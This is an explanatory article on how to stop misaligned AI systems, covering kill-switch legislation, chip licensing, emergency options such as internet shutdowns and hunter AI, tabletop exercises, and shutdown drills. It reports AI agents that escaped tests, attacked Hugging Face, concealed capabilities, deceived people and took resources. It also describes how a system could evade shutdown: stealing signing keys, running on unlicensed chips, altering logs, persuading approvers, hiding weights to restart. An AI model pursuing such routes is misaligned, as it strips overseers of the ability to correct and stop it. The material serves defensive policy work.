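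A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would make it easier to revoke AI agents' access across different companies. It would direct the federal standards agency to write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and letting people grant and revoke their access (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

Someone still has to notice the problem before revoking anything. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten, and only eight were caught every time.

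### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed putting the switch in the chip. The chip would run only while it held a valid operating licence. Such a licence could work as follows:

1. An authority writes a short file containing the chip's serial number and an expiry date, and signs it with a secret digital key.
2. A security module, a small protected processor on the chip, checks the signature. It holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.
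3. If the signature, serial number and date are all valid, the module lets the rest of the chip run.
4. When the licence expires, the module stops or slows the chip until a new licence arrives.

The authority can stop an AI system by not renewing the licences. The system couldn't prevent this by blocking incoming messages, because the chips would stop without a renewal.

The original proposal was largely about export controls. CNAS (2024) suggested starting with firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and linking licences to the terms on which the US allowed the chip's export. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a much faster version for emergencies. He told Hall that the authorities would send each data-centre chip a keep-alive signal, and the chip would stop if no signal arrived within a minute.

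The security module receives no signal if the authority refuses permission, but also if somebody cuts a cable. If a chip can run for a while without a signal, a misaligned system can therefore run for just as long after people try to stop it. Suppose the connection to the authority fails for five minutes 20 times a year, for three hours twice a year and for two days once every five years. The table assumes that 1,000 agents each take one action per second.

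| Licence lasts | Most actions after renewals stop | Accidental shutdowns per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60,000 | 22.2 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 2.2 |
| 1 day | 86 million | 0.2 |
| 30 days | 2.6 billion | 0 |

Each accidental shutdown would stop every chip that relied on the connection, including those serving hospitals. A one-hour licence might be a reasonable compromise for some data centres, because it would expire before an agent could copy a trillion-parameter model over a one-gigabit connection, which takes 2.2 hours. But many services could not accept two unplanned shutdowns a year without a backup.

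Using several authorities would reduce outages. If each authority were unavailable 0.1% of the time, a chip that depended on one would lose almost nine hours a year. A chip that needed approval from any two of three would lose about a minute and a half, provided that the authorities' failures were independent. No single authority could stop the chip or keep it running, but an emergency stop would require two of them to agree.

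### How much of this exists

Nitzberg told Hall in September 2026 that an AI kill switch was still more "an aspiration than a reality". Some of its parts exist. According to Fist (2024), Nvidia's chips for training AI contain secure cryptographic modules. In November 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security showed how the security module in an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. According to CNAS, cited by Scribner, existing technology would have to be hardened against sophisticated attempts to bypass it.

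A working system would also need an authority to issue the licences and chip makers willing to take part. Nvidia has opposed the idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not and should not have kill switches.

### Tampering, old chips and control of the key

An owner with the chip in a laboratory can try to alter or bypass the security module. CNAS considers three settings, in which people with access to the chips have little intention of cheating, cheat secretly or cheat openly. A misaligned system on rented servers would be easier to defend against than a government with a chip laboratory, because the system couldn't touch the hardware without human help. Engineers have also proposed spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would check for permission and block essential operations without it, so disabling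 just one wouldn't defeat the licence.

Chips already sold are harder to control. Firmware updates could add a licence check to some of them, but their owners might refuse to install it. Suppose every new chip has a check and the world's stock of chips doubles each year. After three years, only one eighth of the stock would be unlicensed, but there would be as many unlicensed chips as before, apart from those that had broken. A hidden headquarters of the kind Karnofsky imagines might need only about 1,000 chips. Licensing could therefore prevent a misaligned system from growing long before it could prevent the system from surviving on unlicensed chips.

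CNAS also says the countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip had the mechanism. Buyers might not trust whoever held the key. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown, and the company denied that the chip had any such feature.

The June order shows why an American company might worry too. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass one model's safeguards. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic refusing contract terms the Pentagon wanted, while others said the company had invited it by describing its products as dangerous. Either way, a government would have much more power if it could turn off chips instead of having to send a company a letter.

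In a later primer on hardware controls, CNAS (2024) distinguishes good designs from bad ones. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in its phones and laptops, blocks unauthorised software while protecting the customer's privacy. The Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Customers distrusted it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use its encryption while blocking the government's access. A chip licence could fail for the same reasons.

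Attackers could also target the licensing authority. A hostile state might flood the authority's servers to stop chips throughout a country. A misaligned system would have more reason to steal the signing key, which would let it license its own chips. Longer licences make the key easier to protect, because staff could sign 30-day licences on an offline computer in a locked room. Sending a signal every minute requires a signing computer that is always online.

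### The September 2026 debate

Public interest in kill switches rose sharply in September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. According to Hall, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had raised the idea of mandatory kill switches by Monday 14 September. RTL Today reports more cautiously that Clark believes they "may need to be made mandatory".

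On the same day, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had taken the opposite view and rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline quotes the argument that superintelligent systems created in the US would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a British switch to stop a system abroad, but a national law could still cover models in British data centres and robots on British streets.

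Two days later the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act. Its sponsor, Republican John Kennedy, wanted every advanced model sold in the US to have a kill switch controlled by its developer rather than the government. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected that such a broad rule could cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

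President Trump called fears of extinction a hoax and opposed a mandatory switch, although Scribner quotes him as saying that people will "always have something to stop them". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, dismissed the discussion on the grounds that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down, according to Giella, who reports that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. Gates may be right about present systems, but a law written only after such an event would come too late to help with it. Monitoring would also not replace a switch, since an alarm is useful only if somebody can then stop the system.

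California went further than the federal government by ordering state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models by 16 November, according to Mills (2026) in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*. But recommendations don't bind companies. Wintermeier (2026) wrote on 20 October in *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* that no US national regulation yet included a kill switch. The June order had shown, however, that the government could use its export powers to force a company to disable a model, without a law written for the purpose.

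### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended.

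*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text uses financial thresholds. It covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and a company that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

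Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all users' access or suspend particular accounts. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which means any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
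- loss of control, which includes the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users where feasible and confirm its compliance, which the department would then check. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

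The bill would not clearly have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and as Broadband Breakfast notes, the Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The German broadcaster DW makes a similar objection. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still apply. An unreleased model would probably fall outside the bill anyway. Congress could fix this by covering any model above the cost threshold, released or not, and ending the testing exemption as soon as an agent reached an outside system.

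The bill would also do little about models that anyone can download. A company that publishes a model's weights can shut down its own servers, but not its customers' copies. When the department updated the definitions, it would have to consider how companies release weights, but no definition could give a company control of those copies.

### Whether the rules cover robots

The US bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously, so a robot controlled by a very expensive model could qualify. But the duties are written for companies that offer a model through an online service or something similar, and they don't require a robot to have a physical stop. A smaller model running on the robot itself would probably cost too little to qualify.

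For uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (Article 14). As adopted in 2024, the law would apply this requirement from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

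Article 14 doesn't apply directly to a general-purpose model that many products share. Under a separate part of the Act, the Commission can ask the developer of such a model to restrict or withdraw it.

| Rule | General-purpose models | Robots and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill | Yes, above the cost and revenue thresholds | Perhaps, but without a physical stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not directly | Those whose AI counts as high-risk |
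| EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027 | No | Machinery, through emergency-stop requirements |
| California's driverless-car rules | No | Driverless cars, including a manual override |

None of these rules would require a single drill that stopped both a model and the machines it was directing. If a cloud model controlled 1,000 warehouse robots, its developer could comply with the US bill by stopping the model, even if the robots kept following their last instructions. The robots' maker could comply with the machinery rules by putting a stop button on each robot, even though no one could press all 1,000 at once.

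### Why a company might not use its switch

Thierry Poibeau, an AI researcher at France's national research centre, told the news agency AFP (republished by RTL Today) that no single person controls AI as a whole. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that talk of a single switch was "reductive" because so many technologies are connected. These are good objections to one switch for all AI, but the US bill would instead require each large company to be able to stop its own models. Anthropic's response in June suggests this is feasible.

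Michael Vermeer's objection, that using a switch costs a company money, is harder to answer. Kahn noted that the June order might also make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic's planned share offering. Fines could influence some companies more than others. A model that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million daily fine would cost far more than obeying a shutdown order. If the model earns $50 billion a year, the same fine is about 15% of its daily revenue. The bill would also let the government ask a court to enforce its rules, which might matter more to the largest companies.

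Fines for disobeying a shutdown order give a company little reason to stop its model before it receives one. A company that stopped its model early could lose customers to rivals that kept theirs running. Congress could encourage early shutdowns by protecting companies from lawsuits over shutdowns made in good faith, or by making the penalty for an incident much higher if the company had ignored an alarm.

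The people in charge may also have to decide whether to shut a system down before they know much. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The US bill is reasonably clear about who and what, but less satisfactory about when. An agent that pursued any unintended goal could count as a loss of control, however minor the consequences, yet the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred.

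A short pause is easier to decide on early, because a lower chance of harm justifies it. Suppose stopping a model costs $6 million an hour and the feared harm would cost $1 billion. A one-hour pause that would prevent the harm is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.6%. A 24-hour pause would cost $144 million, so the chance would have to be above 14.4%. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts relies on similar reasoning. The US bill would also have the department consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version.

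### A drill that would show a switch works

The US bill provides for an audit after an emergency order, but by then it might be too late to discover that the switch was broken. It doesn't explicitly require regular drills. A useful drill would come without warning, at a time chosen by an outside auditor, and would include unreleased models and copies on other companies' clouds.

Before the drill, a test team could run a harmless agent inside the company and tell it to stay active. The agent might create extra accounts, save credentials and start copies under other names. The auditor would then order a shutdown and record how long staff took to decide, how long the command took to reach the known copies, and whether any hidden copies survived. In July OpenAI found one research model still running six days after it had reported shutting them all down, a kind of mistake the drill should reveal.

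The auditor shouldn't rely only on the company's software to confirm that the copies have stopped, since the agent might have altered the records. Separate electricity meters would help, because a busy server draws much more power than an idle one. After the company revoked the agent's passwords and keys, the auditor could try each one and count how many services still accepted it.

Licensed chips would need a very low failure rate. If 0.1% of a million chips kept running without a licence, those 1,000 chips would be enough for the hidden headquarters described earlier. An auditor who withheld the signal from 3,000 randomly chosen chips and saw all of them stop could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%. To be equally confident that it was below 0.01%, or 100 chips in a million, the auditor would have to test about 30,000. The auditor would also have to choose the chips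 from an independent list and visit the sites, because an owner who had tampered with some chips would try to keep them out of the sample.

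## What could be done once a system has spread

An off switch is useful only on machines whose owners are known and willing to use it. If copies of a misaligned system were already running on stolen or rented computers in many countries, people would need other ways to stop them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), considers an extreme case in which a system is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. Vermeer looked for measures that could work globally and that the United States could take quickly and alone, and he examined three: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools built to fight the system. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he thinks people too readily "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities."

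### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which generates the pulse. The first part of the pulse is very short and induces voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it. A slower part can damage power grids. In 1962 a US test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

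One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is strong, meaning above 75% of its peak, over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it with strong fields would take

0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The detonations would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them, which might give the system time to react. The United States has several thousand warheads, though Vermeer notes that these would also need suitable designs and missiles to carry them. A harder problem is that covering a tenth of the land would be enough only if people knew which tenth to target.

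Even with enough weapons, three other conditions would have to hold. The pulse would have to do enough damage, and nobody can confirm that it would without setting one off. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, leaving about 50 volts in the same antenna, and large computing sites may have similar shielding. The attack would also have to damage the system more than it harmed people. A system with shielded robots or backup copies might survive while people lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from launching their own weapons, even though the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war.

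Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all of these conditions could be met. Authorities would have to know where the system was running to aim the pulse, and if they knew that, they could cut the power there instead. It is therefore hard to think of a case in which a pulse would be the best choice.

### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the system from copying itself and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to shut the internet down.

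One option is to disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change. A capable system might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

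The second is to attack the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government might be able to get all 12 to act. But many other servers store copies of the information, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI system that had saved the numerical addresses could carry on without the lookups, which most people could not do.

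The third is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would remain.

A partial shutdown that left these links working could greatly slow the spread of large models, but it would barely hinder coordination between existing copies. If a copy's connection fell from one gigabit to 10 megabits per second, sending a trillion-parameter model would take days instead of hours, but sending a 1,000-character message would still take less than a millisecond.

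None of these methods would remove the system. People would have to find and delete its copies without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and water companies also tried to work without it.

### AI tools against the system

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but also highly speculative. One type, which his colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the misaligned system. It would have to break into computers and keep changing itself to survive the system's attempts to delete it. Ideally it would have its own kill switch, but the misaligned system might find and use it.

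The other type, hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the misaligned system and delete them. It would need to be capable enough to beat that system and still remain under human control. Vermeer warns that the two requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions that kept the hunter under control could also make it lose. The hunter's main advantage would be that people could give it whole data centres to run on, whereas the misaligned system might have to steal computing power one machine at a time.

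Even a simple program that spreads to remove another can do harm. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both worms used. Welchia had no goals of its own and did roughly what its author seems to have intended, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one used by the US Navy.

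Vermeer suggests combining the options by first sending in the tools that hunt the system's copies, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the tools would need the internet to reach the copies, so shutting it down too early would protect any copies they had not yet found.

### Smaller and shared responses

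Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be effective against a system that has spread worldwide, that planning with other countries before a crisis could make better options available, and that preventing such a crisis is especially important because there may be no good remedy.

The first conclusion depends partly on the conditions he set. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the system. He says these are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. His paper is therefore good evidence against relying on one country's dramatic last-minute action, but it offers little evidence about what many smaller, coordinated actions could achieve.

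Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, ranks the possible responses by severity. The mildest are confined to a single data centre. The next level includes shutting down cloud regions, restricting networks and recalling robots. The most severe is a widespread shutdown of power and industry, which could itself endanger billions of people. If an AI system is deliberately resisting, officials would move up through these levels and keep each measure in place until they confirmed that the threat was gone. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading.

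Gruetzemacher suggests using the severe measures once an incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. That would be too late for a system that spread quietly before causing harm. Officials would do better to compare the damage a measure would do with the harm they expect if they wait.

The system could also restart after being contained. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides pieces of its weights on people's phones and computers, along with a small program that reads the news. When the program finds that officials have lifted the restrictions, it reassembles the system, which might then run very slowly. The surest remedy would be to replace the computers and network equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks people would be unlikely to do this unless the damage had been close to existential.

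Bargaining might take fewer resources. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines a system that flees because it can't safely design a successor that shares its goals, and discusses kill switches as a source of leverage. People might offer to preserve one copy of the system if it revealed where its other copies were. But they would have trouble checking that it had revealed them all. The system would also have trouble trusting them to keep the deal.

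### The Robot Insurgency exercise

All these responses depend on officials realising that they are facing an AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that tested how officials might cope with uncertainty about this. In the exercise, attackers used a cyberattack to take over robots, drones and driverless vehicles, as well as water and power systems.

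RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025, each time with different people. About 50 took part, including 17 current or former US officials. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council, who had to advise the president. In the first half, an attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

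In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI system, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks, which they could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

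The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything, but didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could do it. Some thought off switches would have to be physically built in. In two of the runs, players discussed whether the public should help, perhaps by destroying machines, but could not agree.

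Identifying the attacker may take longer than a week. In July 2026, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face 11 days after the attack began, even though it had its own records to check. A government facing agents from an unknown developer would have less information.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what would work. RAND wrote the scenario so that the agents had already spread, and the players' choices in the first half were not tested against a real opponent. One of the four groups included only one current or former official. Still, the players in every run faced the same problem of attribution, which would exist even if the AI system were much less capable.

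### Warning levels and emergency plans

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two similar exercises in April and June 2025. In the first, players representing US agencies and foreign governments received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, and then signs of foreign interference. One player, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events (Institute for Security and Technology, *Responding to the Unknown*, 2025). *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the exercises confirmed a gap in policymakers' knowledge of what loss of control could involve.

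To help close that gap, they propose a warning scale. At Level 0, AI systems operate normally. At Level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research, and by Level 3 it forms a consistent pattern across several real deployments. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work.

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute rated that summer's incidents Level 2 on the scale. The rating shows how hard such a scale could be to use in a hurry. The signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment, and three or more kinds of worrying behaviour in a single case. The institute found three kinds in AISI's hacking test: deception, manipulation and taking resources without permission. AISI reported no resulting harm, so Level 2 is reasonable if Level 4 requires all of those signs. But an official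 who thought one sign was enough would declare a Level 4 emergency.

Officials also need to know what to do at each level. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that players in all three sessions also struggled to define when repeated cyberattacks become a national crisis, though the exercises concerned criminals using AI rather than a misaligned system.

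Some rules now cover loss of control, and Apollo Research points to California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to report, usually within 15 days, any loss of control that kills or injures someone. Such a report would help investigators but would often come too late to help contain a system that was still spreading.

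The response frameworks that Gruetzemacher reviewed in May 2026 were researchers' proposals, and governments may have plans they haven't published. Gruetzemacher notes that the public can't tell how well US plans would work if critical infrastructure were lost nationwide. AI companies are also preparing for a major incident, but the planning that Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* is for the public's reaction, not for stopping a system.

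### Hardening power, water and networks

People could make an AI system's potential targets harder to control and easier to run without computers, rather than trying to remove every copy of the system. In December 2015, for example, attackers took over Ukrainian grid operators' computers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) recommends this kind of "analogue resilience" against autonomous cyberweapons.

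Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that safeguards could work even against a far more intelligent opponent, because physics and mathematics would still limit it. For example, if a message is encrypted with a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once, nobody can decode it without the key. The system might try to get the key by deceiving the people who guard it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would therefore require several people to approve an action, which would also make an attempt at deception more likely to be noticed.

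Suppose three people must approve, and the system has a 10% chance of persuading each of them. If the chances are independent, it succeeds at a given site 0.1% of the time. Across 1,000 sites, it would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if people report half of the attempts they refuse, the system has only about a 0.1% chance of making even ten attempts without being reported. The protection comes mostly from detection, and depends on somebody noticing that the reports are related. It would be much weaker if one trick, such as a forged order from a manager, could fool all three people.

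*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues against relying on these defences. People have already defeated some of them. The Stuxnet worm, for example, got into an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet. Improving security could take years, and there is a huge amount to protect, including food, water, weapons and a growing number of driverless cars. A system that invented new weapons might avoid the defences altogether. The essay still supports hardening, because it would also protect people against criminals, hostile states and models that anyone can download.

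Hardening could also make officials more willing to act, because a less disruptive shutdown is worthwhile at a lower chance of harm from the AI system. If manual controls, local radio and paper records cut the damage from disconnecting a region's networks to a tenth, a tenth of the chance would be enough to justify doing it. Gruetzemacher adds that a system might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it knew that people could withstand shutting down its infrastructure.

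The objections show that hardening can't protect everything, but they are weaker when applied to the power and water systems whose loss would do the most harm. Unlike the 150 nuclear explosions, manual controls on these systems would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped. They would also keep the main means of shutting down data centres under human control. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries that want to compete in AI should make resilience a core part of their national AI strategy.

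### Measuring whether people could push a system back

The most useful measurement would compare how fast a system spreads with how fast defenders remove it. Suppose each copy sets up a new one every two days on average, and defenders take three days to find and delete a copy. Each copy then produces 1.5 others before it is deleted, so the total grows. If defenders need only one day, each copy produces 0.5, and 1,000 copies shrink to about one after ten generations. Defenders would not have to stop every copy at once, as long as they removed copies faster than new ones appeared.

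Researchers could measure both rates on several thousand computers with no physical connection to any other network. They would release an AI agent with instructions to spread and stay active, then have defenders try to remove it. They could repeat the test with slower connections, or with hunter/killer tools, to see how much each helped. The defenders should begin with only the evidence a real victim would have. In some runs the intruder should be a human team, so that the test also measures how long defenders take to tell people from AI agents and how often they get it wrong.

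A second exercise would disconnect a town's power and water operators from outside networks for three days, with emergency crews standing by. It would show how long staff could keep services running by hand, and so how much disruption a real shutdown would cause.

The test of removal should continue after the defenders believe they have finished. Researchers could leave the computers running for several months, feed them news that the emergency is over, and check whether any hidden copies start again.
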